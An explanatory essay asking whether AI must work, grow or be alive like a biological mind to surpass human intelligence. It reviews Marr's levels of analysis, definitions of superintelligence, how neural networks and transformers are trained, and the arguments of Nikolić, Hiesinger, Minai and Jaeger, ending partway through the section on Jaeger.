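# Must AI become like a natural, self-improving mind to surpass human intelligence?

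## What does the claim say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. Its researchers have always had one working example, natural intelligence, which is the intelligence of evolved organisms. These organisms develop intelligence as their bodies grow, and they keep learning for as long as they live. Some researchers hold that a machine can exceed human thinking only if it works, grows or improves itself as natural minds do. Others expect systems that are built quite differently to surpass human thinking through scaling, which means improving a system mainly by giving it more data, more computation and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

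The necessity claim is that AI can surpass human intelligence only by becoming algorithmically similar to biological minds, that is, by solving problems through the same kind of procedure. Neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers have put forward versions of it, some much stronger than others, and people switch between them.

The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks, programs that link many simple units, each a loose model of a nerve cell. Giacaglia, in *Making Things Think*, quotes Hinton as convinced that brain-like computation is "the only way to get artificial intelligence to work". In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton gave a milder reason for studying the brain, "it's the thing that works", which leaves open whether something else would work too. By 2023 Hinton had changed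 position because, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, AI models had far fewer connections than a brain yet held, by Hinton's estimate, a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and whatever one copy of a model learned, every other copy could have at once. A year later, according to Analytics India Magazine, Hinton no longer believed even the weaker claim that making networks more like brains would make them better.

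Recent papers also make stronger and weaker versions of the claim. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (2025) calls it "essential" to draw on the human brain to overcome the limits of current AI. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) recommends biological plausibility as an engineering strategy for getting past the limits of scaling, but accepts that a future synthetic intelligence may diverge from biology. A single success by a machine unlike the brain would undermine the claim that drawing on the brain is essential, but biological plausibility could still be a useful engineering strategy.

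### What "biologically inspired" can mean

Writers on both sides use "biologically inspired" and "brain-like" for at least four different things.

Historical ancestry is the weakest relation. A method has it if its inventors took the idea from the study of nerves or animals, however much the idea changed later. Sharing an algorithm is a stronger relation, and the one the necessity claim is about. A machine shares an algorithm with a brain if it solves a problem through the same kind of steps, whether or not anybody copied them on purpose.

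An AI could also resemble a natural mind in how it comes about. Brains get their structure from evolution and from growth within a lifetime, and the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger and the neuroscientist Danko Nikolić have each argued that AI needs something comparable. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) similarly takes self-organisation, evolutionary adaptation and feedback loops as a blueprint for silicon, and explicitly does not require "wetware". In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines a natural being as one that has evolved and develops, and an artificial being as one that a natural being has created. By these definitions, a machine built by people would be artificial even if it thought exactly as a person does.

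The most demanding reading is that intelligence requires living material. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) associates this reading with strong sceptics such as the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn. On this view, intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, and something inherent in the biological process probably rules out any other kind. If that is right, "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer, and nothing a computer does could count as a counterexample. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and the researcher Camilo Signorelli have defended related positions based on life and on consciousness.

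A system can be like a natural mind in one of these ways without being like it in the others. A faithful simulation of a brain on a chip would share the brain's algorithm but not its material. Nerve tissue in a dish is living material, but it might compute in a way that no brain does. A program produced by thousands of rounds of artificial selection could have an evolutionary history but an algorithm unlike anything in nature. So an argument for one kind of likeness needs further support before it applies to the others.

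### Problem, procedure and hardware

The usual starting point for deciding whether two systems share an algorithm is a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still presents it as the standard approach. Marr separated three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information. The computational level covers what the device works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level is the physical machinery.

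Marr's own example is a cash register. It has to add, and what shoppers expect of a bill shows why. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Returning an item should bring the spending on it back to zero. These conditions determine that the operation is addition, but not how it is carried out.

Two children can solve 37 + 25 with different algorithms. One adds the right-hand digits, gets 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62. The other starts at 37 and counts up 25 times, also reaching 62. They solve the same problem with the same sort of brain, and nobody could tell from their correct answers which method each child used. But the methods differ in how many steps they take. Carrying takes one step per column, so adding two six-digit numbers takes about six steps, while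 counting may take hundreds of thousands. The methods also lead to different mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 52, while one who loses count gets something like 61 or 63.

The cash register usually adds column by column and carries, so it may use the same algorithm as the first child, even though it is built from wires and transistors. Marr also describes a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe. Results, algorithm and material can vary largely independently, so "works like a brain" is ambiguous until someone says which level they mean.

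Researchers can also use errors to find out which algorithm a brain uses. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same computational problem, matching the images from the left and right eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first. Marr warned against inferring algorithms from recordings of nerve cells alone, at least until researchers know what problem the cells help to solve.

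The scheme also answers the common objection that a brain works in parallel while a computer works one step at a time. Marr argues that anything programmed in parallel can also run serially, so this difference is no reason to think a computer can't do the same tasks, though it may do them slowly.

Marr called the levels only loosely coupled, and how loosely matters here. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that the brain's algorithms depend heavily on its physical makeup, but only on a few details of it. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, and they have limited energy and space. When Whittington and Dorrell put such limits into artificial networks that also have to solve a task, the networks predict brain responses down to the tuning of single cells. If they are right, a machine may need only a few constraints to arrive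 at algorithms like the brain's. By the same reasoning, a machine without those constraints is freer to settle on a different algorithm.

Another version of necessity applies only at the level of the problem. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes that any system that must adapt to persist has to perform six operations: regulate its energy, select what matters among its inputs, evaluate things as good or bad for it, locate itself and other things, tell itself apart from its surroundings, and adjust to experience. On this view, AI can take that list of functions from biology rather than the brain's neural design. Page offers the theory as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it does not support the necessity claim, because two systems can perform all six operations by different procedures, just as two children can use different methods to add.

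Marr's levels leave out how a system gains its abilities. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (van Gerven, 2017) illustrates this with the barn owl, which finds its prey by sound. The owl's problem is to locate the source of a sound. Its algorithm compares when the sound reaches each ear, and cells in a part of the brainstem carry out the comparison. This describes the adult owl, but it doesn't explain how an individual owl adapts to changes in its surroundings or how owls evolved this mechanism. Poggio later proposed learning and evolution as additional levels of explanation. The claim that AI must grow as brains do concerns these added levels.

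### What counts as surpassing people

In the narrowest sense, a machine surpasses people when it beats them at a particular task. Pocket calculators did this long ago with arithmetic. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more impressive example, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, do not count it as superintelligent because it is superhuman in only one domain.

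The broad sense of "surpass human intelligence" makes the necessity claim important. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The 1998 definition deliberately allows any material, including digital computers and cultured cortical tissue, and also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious.

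Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, set an even higher standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a formal reference point. This score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, and its definition doesn't refer to brains.

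People sometimes also use "surpassing human intelligence" to mean having everything that makes human thought human. Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, accepts that AI may become more capable than people "on almost every measure" but denies that this would make it superior. Stewart argues that AI would still lack a central nervous system, which lets people feel pain, joy and love, and which nobody can manufacture or simulate. In this sense, the necessity claim is close to true by definition, so no test result could count against it. It may still matter greatly for what machines deserve or what people should value.

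A related mistake is to confuse how well a system performs (human-level intelligence) with how it does so (human-like intelligence). Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a way to measure performance. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Citing Marr, they focus on what a system accomplishes and take no position on its mechanism.

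Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, go further and treat human-like intelligence as one of many possible forms of general intelligence. People find it hard to multiply two six-digit numbers and easy to recognise a friend in a photograph, while for computers the reverse was long true. A machine that caught up with people at everything would therefore already be far ahead of them at many things, and its mix of strengths would not be human-like.

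Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human breadth, require human-like processes, so they settle by definition whether AGI must work like a human mind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) sensibly recommends leaving this requirement out, because whether human-like outcomes need human-like processes is an empirical question.

### What would refute the claim

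According to the necessity claim, any possible system that surpasses people must be algorithmically similar to a biological mind. One system that surpasses people without that similarity is enough to refute the claim. Failures by unbrainlike machines can never prove it, although a long run of failures at the same obstacle would be some evidence for it. The brain's success does not prove it either, because it shows only that one way of reaching human-level intelligence works. It does not show whether other ways would work or, strictly, whether going beyond the human level is possible.

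The claims that biology helps and that it uses fewer resources could both be true even if something quite unlike a brain succeeded, so a counterexample of that kind would not refute them. Testing them requires comparing results on the same task and budget, with and without the biological feature. Korteling and colleagues put organic brains at millions of times the energy efficiency of computers. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) explains that digital hardware needs a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but separates software from hardware, so exactly the same model can run on different machines. Very low-power analog hardware, which would mimic biology by exploiting the quirks of one particular device, gives up that separation. The choice between them is about the resources needed to implement a model. But if the nonbiological route were so expensive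 that nobody could ever pay for it, biology would be necessary in practice, and a defender of the claim may argue this.

A serious form of the necessity claim grants that other machines could in principle surpass human intelligence, but holds that no feasible training would get them there. In *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Čevora (2019) argues that an artificial neural network with enough units can approximate any function, including whatever function a biological neuron performs, so its crude resemblance to real neurons does not limit which functions it can approximate. (The mathematical result behind this covers continuous functions over a bounded range of inputs.) But Čevora adds the condition that the network can be trained in finite time, which leaves room for the necessity claim. What the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson counts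 against the claim, since it holds that general methods which exploit more computation tend to outperform human-like processes built in by hand.

Both sides can also make the claim untestable by changing what counts as being like a natural mind, which should mean using the same algorithm. A defender can change the standard to shared origins by responding to each new AI success with the point that neural networks came from neuroscience. A critic can change it to shared material by calling every program unlike a brain because it runs on silicon.

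### How biological are present systems?

Whether today's AI could supply a counterexample depends partly on how unlike a brain it is, and the answer varies from part to part.

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. Robinson's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton* gives Hinton's account of it. Each input is a number with an adjustable weight. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and its output depends on the total. The output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is a simple function. A common choice of f returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

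Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace the ancestry of artificial neural networks to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described neurons as on–off logical units, and to Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. But artificial neurons resemble real ones only loosely. Real neurons send discrete spikes. Čevora does not think this matters much, since the rate of spiking is continuous, but lists other differences that are harder to dismiss. A single real neuron performs many separate processing operations, hormones alter its behaviour, and it tires, whereas the common function f has no upper limit.

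According to MIT Technology Review, the Perceptron of the 1950s had only an input layer and an output layer, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could perform only the most basic functions. Networks with layers in between can do much more, but they need good weights. Hinton and others developed backpropagation in the 1980s to find them. The network processes an example and produces an output, and a formula measures the error E. The algorithm then goes backwards through the layers, using calculus to work out how a small change in each weight w would change E. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η(∂E/∂w), where η is a small step size. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples.

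Backpropagation is the part with the least basis in biology. Čevora traces it to differentiation, which is mathematics far older than any knowledge of neurons. Neurons barely send signals backwards, if at all. Paired cells with feedback connections could in principle perform backpropagation, but as of 2019 Čevora knew of no convincing demonstration of it in a brain.

People once expected backpropagation to reach a limit, which bears on the claim that AI must become like a natural mind. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic and did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, and suggested that Hebb's more realistic rule might do better. The New Statesman reports that Hinton long believed that following a gradient in a computer could not surpass a brain with millions of years of evolution behind it. Yet by about 2016, Hinton told Robinson, researchers could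 train networks with around a billion weights, so biological implausibility had been a poor guide to what would scale. Hinton even raised the possibility that the computer's learning rule was better than the brain's.

Other components have mixed origins. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system inspired convolution, which slides one small filter across an image to look for a feature. Convolution is also good engineering because it leaves far fewer weights to adjust. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models (LLMs), came out of research on machine translation in 2017. An LLM splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. At each position, the transformer scores how relevant the earlier positions are, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends in information from those positions in those proportions.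 To predict "was" instead of "were" after "The dog that chased the cats", the network has to draw on "dog" rather than the nearer "cats". Many such layers, alternating with layers of ordinary artificial neurons, produce a probability for every possible next word.

Engineers call this operation "attention", and Shankar and colleagues hold that it and other features of LLMs mirror processes in the brain. They may be right about some of the parallels, but a parallel noticed afterwards is not evidence that a feature was derived from the brain, nor is a loose parallel evidence that LLMs and brains use the same algorithm. Čevora thinks that when artificial networks do tackle tasks as brains do, it is usually because their designers made them that way.

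Training an LLM begins with pretraining. The network predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards that follow the system's own actions, usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely in future. Reinforcement learning comes partly from the psychology of animal learning and partly from control engineering. Pretraining has no close counterpart in an animal's life. Rosenbloom describes it as only an approximation to lifelong learning, because all the learning finishes before real performance begins. Continual learning means learning new things throughout use without losing the old ones, as people mostly manage to do.

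AI can also resemble natural minds without imitating neurons, because LLMs learn chiefly from text that people wrote. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems, at least to some degree, to produce models that can reason with human abstractions. They leave open whether this is enough to make up for the different way machines perceive the world. An LLM may therefore owe a good part of its ability to natural minds even if it shares none of their algorithms.

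## Why might an AI have to grow and develop as brains do?

Engineers decide the structure of an LLM before training begins, and almost everything it can do comes from adjusting weights that start out random. Brains, by contrast, grow from a single cell, and their neurons begin signalling to one another before birth. Some abilities also need no teaching, such as a spider's ability to weave a web. Three researchers think this difference will limit AI. Danko Nikolić thinks AI lacks a level of adaptation that organisms have, and Peter Robin Hiesinger thinks it lacks information that brains acquire by growing. Ali Minai, an engineer who studies complex systems, wants researchers to start AI again from the biology of whole animals.

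### Nikolić's missing level

*Practopoiesis* (Nikolić, 2014) proposes a theory of how living things adapt. In this theory, mechanisms at one level build or adjust the mechanisms at the level above, and each level gets its own feedback from the environment. Nikolić calls each such step a traverse and classifies systems by how many they have. A book has none, because it stores information but never acts on it. A thermostat has one, which runs from room temperature to the heating. A neural network that learns has two, because its learning rule changes its connections and its connections produce its behaviour.

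A person adapts at three levels. Slow learning mechanisms rooted in the genes set up rules for fast adaptation, those rules retune the network of neurons within a second or so to suit the situation, and the network then acts. A species has a fourth level, because evolution changes the genes. Nikolić thinks AI lacks the fast retuning. *AI-Kindergarten* (Nikolić, 2016) illustrates it with a simple picture that a child can see as a car and, a moment later, as a table with two chairs. On this view, an AI that had learned only from photographs of cars would be hopeless at the task.

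In *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence*, Nikolić (2017) used the theory to argue against deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The argument rests on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a system needs at least as many states as the thing it controls. Nikolić adds that everyday life presents far more situations than a two-level system of realistic size can tell apart, and that a third level would supply the missing variety. The paper concludes that fixed architectures will not be enough, and that deep networks need mechanisms to change their architectures rapidly.

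In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) calculates that a brain that has stopped learning has a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states. This assumes about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each storing about 4.6 bits, or roughly 24 distinguishable settings. But an English speaker with a vocabulary of 15,000 words can form about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of the pattern adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. A two-level brain should therefore be unable to tell most of these sentences apart, but people do so easily.

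This calculation fails because the numbers of settings for separate synapses should be multiplied, not added. Two synapses with 24 settings each have 24 × 24 = 576 joint states, not 48. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the number of joint states has more than a hundred trillion digits. Nikolić does multiply when estimating the variety of a three-level brain (10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 10²²), which is why the brain appears to have an advantage. The lower figure would matter if a brain had to store a separate template for every situation, which is roughly how Nikolić pictures memory. But a child who can add single digits and carry can add any two six-digit numbers, although there are about 800 billion such pairs. Similarly, a network can handle unfamiliar sentences by combining what it has learned about words and their arrangement.

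By the same arithmetic, a two-level brain with enough variety would weigh about 15,000 tonnes, so Nikolić's argument rules out only two-level machines of a reasonable size.

Fast retuning could still be a good idea even though the argument that it is necessary fails, but it is less clear that AI lacks it. A transformer's attention already changes the effective connections between positions with every input, and LLMs can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input, both without any change to the weights. Nikolić could reply that attention is part of how the network processes inputs, not a separate level. That may be right by definition, but someone would still have to show what a machine cannot do without the extra level.

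Nikolić has since turned to building the missing level. *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić* describes it as "stateful gates" that would sit between the network and its learning algorithm and temporarily rewire the network. Nikolić modelled them on a family of proteins in the membranes of neurons, which he believes reroute the brain's circuits within a fraction of a second. He expects gates to remove the need for huge amounts of data and computation, and blames a "Brute Force Zeitgeist" for the industry's lack of interest. By late 2024 he had released code in which gates carried out logical operations, but had not yet implemented learning for them, so the benefits were still a prediction.

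### Raising machines in a kindergarten

Nikolić proposes AI-Kindergarten as the remedy for the deeper levels. Children start kindergarten with learning rules produced by evolution. Machines lack these, so they would have to acquire good ways of learning as well as knowledge. Sapien Labs' *Raising Robots in AI-Kindergarten* gives Nikolić's description of how this might work. People would interact freely with robots instead of preparing datasets for them, and the robots would gradually pick up human ways of responding. Thousands or even millions of teachers might take part. Between lessons, the robots would pool what they had learned in a virtual playroom. They would begin with simple limb twitches and move on to harder skills in stages. They would also "dream", inventing events to improve what an individual robot had learned and inventing whole lives to improve the machine equivalent of its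 genes.

This is a proposal, though Nikolić's company has built one piece of it, a method called guided transfer learning. *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently* (2023) applies it to small datasets on gene activity. Copies of an already trained network, called scouts, first practise on easier problems. The method records how much each weight changes in each scout and averages the results. These averages then guide which weights the main network changes when it learns the real task. So a machine can acquire something like an inherited disposition to learn through ordinary network training, without growing.

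Nikolić also argues that no machine could skip all this by rewriting its own algorithms, because it can't know what it will learn from its environment until it has learned it. On this view, higher intelligence "can only be evolved". The premise is plausible for knowledge of the outside world, but it shows only that a machine needs experience, not that the experience has to come through evolution or anything like a childhood.

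### Hiesinger and the growing brain

Hiesinger starts from the size of the human genome, which holds about a gigabyte of data, far too little to list every connection in a brain. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, a podcast interview, he argues that a short set of instructions can still produce an elaborate result if it runs for long enough, just as an apple seed grows into a tree without containing a picture of it. He therefore rejects some AI researchers' inference from the genome's size that brains must get nearly everything from learning.

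In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), Hiesinger therefore treats the genome as an algorithm for growth rather than a blueprint. At each step, some genes become active, and their products influence which genes become active next. The same protein can have different effects at different stages. Learning becomes part of this growth. Waves of activity pass through the developing brain before the senses provide any input, and later some parts develop properly only if they receive the right input at the right time.

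Hiesinger uses Rule 110, a procedure for colouring rows of squares, to illustrate why one cannot simply read the result off the genome. Each new row depends only on the row before. A white square turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black square turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other squares keep their colour.

Suppose the first row is white except for one black square. With 1 for black and 0 for white, and leaving out the white squares on either side, the first three rows are 1, 11 and 111. Applying the rule to 111 gives the fourth row. The white square just to the left turns black because its right-hand neighbour is black. The middle square has black on both sides, so it turns white. The two outer squares stay black, which gives 1101. The next rows are 11111, 110001, 1110011 and 11010111. The eighth row isn't obvious from the rule, and the simplest way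 to find it is to work through the seven before it.

According to Hiesinger, no formula gives the thousandth row without growing the pattern. This claim rests on a proof from the 1990s that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. The proof shows that no general method can predict the long-run behaviour of every possible starting row, but it leaves open whether there is a quicker way to the thousandth row from a single black square. Hiesinger also admits that Rule 110 is far too simple to be a good model of brain development. The example still shows that a small genome is no evidence against a large inborn contribution to the brain.

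The argument's next step is weak, because a result can have no shortcut from its original instructions and still be reachable by another route. Even if nobody can predict the eighth row without working through the earlier ones, anybody who has seen it can write down 11010111 directly. A different rule might also produce the same row, or one that serves just as well. Copying the wiring of a human brain would be vastly harder than copying eight digits, but an AI only needs some arrangement that works, not the wiring of any particular brain.

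Hiesinger says that time and energy put information into a growing brain. But running Rule 110 for a thousand rows adds almost no information in one important sense, since "Rule 110, one black square, row 1,000" describes the result completely. A spider's genome is valuable because natural selection weeded out countless genomes that grew less successful spiders. Growth then turned the survivors' genes into nervous systems. Training also discards arrangements that work badly, though it adjusts weights instead of genes. To show that growth is necessary, Hiesinger would have to show that training cannot find arrangements as good, and the comparison with Rule 110 has no bearing on that.

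### Does the argument cover more than human-like intelligence?

Hiesinger's firmest statements are about human-like intelligence. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), Hiesinger calls the success of narrow AI obvious and says that "the sky is the limit". Hiesinger also objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence", arguing that people have a particular type of intelligence, not a certain amount of a general one, just as butterflies have an intelligence suited to their own survival. Making a machine really human would require giving it the type of information that makes human brains human, and Hiesinger sees only one known path to that, the biological one, "with no shortcuts".

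This claim applies only if somebody wants the machine to be human, and a system could greatly exceed people in virtually every domain without being human. The claim also covers only the paths known in 2021, which is weaker than saying that no other path exists. Hiesinger comes closer to claiming necessity in the Brain Inspired interview, suggesting that AI might need evolution and growth to get beyond single tasks. But Hiesinger qualifies this with a "maybe" and offers no separate argument for it.

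Evolving a network through a simulated genome and growth process takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training. Hiesinger told TechTalks that to justify the extra computation, somebody would have to show that the approach can produce something deep learning cannot, and acknowledged that "such a demonstration does not yet exist". On the podcast, Hiesinger said the results were never better than those of deep learning. Hiesinger hoped faster computers would make the approach succeed, as they had with neural networks. That could happen, but people have had the same hope for many methods that never worked.

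### Networks that grow

Several groups have tried growing artificial networks on a small scale. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019) describes a network that starts as a single computational cell, multiplies, and then wires itself using a procedure modelled on how the mammalian visual system develops. It formed the layered structure that engineers normally design by hand for recognising images, and performed about as well as hand-designed networks on standard image classification tasks. So growth can replace some of the designer's work, but this result is no evidence that it can outperform hand design.

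Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, went further and trained the growth process itself. A neural developmental program is a small set of networks. Every artificial neuron runs the same program, much as almost every cell in a body carries the same DNA. Each neuron has a list of numbers describing its state, which it exchanges with its neighbours. One part of the program then determines whether the neuron produces a new one, and another sets the strength of the connections. After a few rounds of growth, the finished network attempts a task, and evolutionary search or backpropagation improves the program based on how well the network did.

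In one experiment, a program with 162 adjustable numbers grew a network from one neuron to ten in four rounds. The network balanced a pole on a cart, a classic control test, with a perfect score in 100 attempts. On a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft on uneven ground, a network of 16 neurons averaged 116 points, below the 200 needed to count as a solution. A version trained with backpropagation classified tiny images of handwritten digits with about 91% accuracy. That version scored 29 on a simulated running robot, compared with 43.1 for a more conventional method that learned to imitate recorded behaviour.

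The digit classifier got 13% of digits right after one step of growth and 93% after 48 steps. But the spacecraft controller peaked at 130 points after 48 steps and fell to 110 after 128. Najarro and colleagues conclude that such programs will need to learn when to stop growing.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about brains. First, the programs were often larger than the networks they grew, so they did not reproduce the genome's remarkable compression, though the researchers expect this to change with longer growth and bigger networks. Second, the same program always grew the same network, whatever happened to the agent during its lifetime. The experiments therefore left out the interaction between growth and experience, which is part of Hiesinger's argument. The results show that developmental programs can produce working controllers and classifiers, but they give no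 sign of an ability that ordinary training lacks. Hiesinger had said that a demonstration of such an ability was missing.

### Minai's deep intelligence

Minai's 2023 framework, "deep intelligence", is broader than the other two. It starts from the observation that only animals with central nervous systems are known to have natural intelligence. Minai thinks their intelligence belongs to the whole organism and comes from adaptation at four speeds: evolution over many generations, development as the body grows, learning through experience, and moment-to-moment changes in behaviour. Most current AI adapts almost entirely through learning. Minai concludes that current methods will not produce the flexible general intelligence of even fairly simple animals, or will do so only with extreme difficulty.

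Several parts of the framework are claims about how biology makes hard problems easier. Modularity means building a system from fairly independent parts, so that evolution can alter or copy one part without breaking the rest. Synergies are groups of muscles or neurons that act together, so an animal can walk by selecting a coordinated pattern, which takes far fewer decisions than controlling every muscle separately. Embodiment, or having a body that acts in the world, keeps an animal's ideas consistent with how things behave.

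Development helps by introducing difficulty gradually. An infant first learns to control a few movements with limited senses, and more possibilities open up as it matures. It therefore faces a series of small learning problems, each building on the last, instead of one enormous problem. Minai cites the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, whose network models learned best when they started with a restricted capacity that later increased, and in some cases did not learn otherwise.

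These are good reasons to expect biological features to be useful, but weaker reasons to think them indispensable. Elman's result concerns particular networks, and ordering the training examples from easy to hard can also make learning gradual, without any growth. Minai wants engineers to add modules and complexity deliberately, following principles that biologists have worked out, rather than repeat evolution. If deliberate design can replace natural selection, there is no obvious reason why something couldn't also replace a body or a period of growth.

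The argument also rests partly on Minai's forecast that making a language model more general would mean adding abilities one at a time, or joining specialist systems together, with no end to the list of tasks. General-purpose LLMs have weakened this premise, because one network can translate, write programs and answer questions on subjects that nobody added separately. Minai also predicted that current methods would far outdo people on many specific and very complex problems, so it would take broad success, not just success on those problems, to count against the framework.

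Dehghani and Levin (2024), in *Bio-inspired AI*, share much of Minai's outlook. They want AI to be organised like living things, in which cells, organs and whole animals each solve problems at their own scale. Yet they hold that biology "should inspire, not constrain, AI design", and warn that following biological models too closely is a kind of overfitting, which means learning an example's incidental details along with its general lessons. Their own examples support the warning by showing that problems can be solved through different mechanisms, though all of these evolved. A slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze without neurons, and ant colonies coordinate their foraging through chemical trails.

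### Can human writing take the place of growth?

Nikolić, Hiesinger and Minai are right that an animal begins life with a great deal of useful information that an untrained network lacks. But a machine doesn't have to grow to get this information if it can get it another way.

AI-Kindergarten assumes that machines can acquire the knowledge evolution built into brains by learning from people. Evolution took far too long for engineers to repeat, so Nikolic proposes to "steal" this knowledge from biology. He compares the approach to schooling, which passes on in a few years what civilisation took some 20,000 years to develop. If human responses can carry this knowledge, text might too. Books, conversations and computer programs record what people notice, how they divide the world into concepts, and how they get from a problem to a solution. The evidence that LLMs can reason with human abstractions,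 at least to some degree, suggests that training recovers a useful part of this knowledge.

Nikolić would probably object that text contains what humans have learned, not the rules that let children learn so quickly. The distinction is fair, and LLMs do read far more words than any child hears. But predicting text well sometimes requires picking up a pattern from the preceding passage, so training on text can also reward quick learning. An LLM that can learn a made-up word from two example sentences and then use it correctly has acquired some ability to learn, as well as facts.

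Writing captures some other abilities much less well. Hiesinger's favourite example is the monarch butterfly, which weighs about half a gram and migrates thousands of kilometres. No library contains the information that its nervous system uses to stay in the air. People also struggle to describe how they keep their balance or catch a ball. The argument that AI must develop as brains do is therefore more persuasive for movement and perception than for mathematics or programming. Even so, a machine might learn these abilities from video, recordings of movement or practice in a simulated body, and none of the three arguments rules this out.

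## Must a mind that surpasses us be alive or conscious?

Other researchers make stronger claims than Nikolić, Hiesinger and Minai, whose claims are about how a mind has to develop. The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks that only things organised like living organisms can have general intelligence. Camilo Signorelli, who works between computer science and neuroscience, thinks a machine would have to be conscious to surpass people. If either is right, no amount of growth or training could turn an ordinary computer program into a superintelligence.

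### What organisms have that algorithms lack

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) adopts seven marks of general intelligence from Herbert Roitblat's book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Jaeger thinks people can formalise (write as exact rules for a machine to follow) only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He traces AI's trouble with the other four to three differences between organisms and algorithms.

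One difference is autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continuously produces and maintains its own parts. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, which the cell maintains by moving substances through its membrane. The membrane is itself made of the cell's fats and proteins, so each part of the process depends on the others. A cell dies if this process stops, which is why things can be good or bad for it. Jaeger calls the resulting ability to pursue goals of one's own natural agency. It doesn't require thought, since even a bacterium swims towards food without being told to. An algorithm's goals come from the people who wrote or trained it, and it can stay on a disk for years without doing anything to maintain itself.

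Jaeger also points to embodiment, by which he means more than having a body. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, but a cell does not. Its genes carry the instructions for building enzymes, some of which read the genes. Putting an algorithm in a robot does not remove the separation, because people still have to supply sensors, motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

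Finally, Jaeger contrasts small and large worlds, a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because, despite its enormous number of positions, the rules determine exactly which moves are legal in each one. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and nobody has defined the problem in advance. Someone who comes home to an odd smell has to work out whether there is a problem before trying to solve it. According to Jaeger, no algorithm can do this in general. To search for a solution, it has to know which facts are relevant, but finding those facts requires another search, and so on without end. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper by Jaeger and colleagues, argues that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what matters to them.

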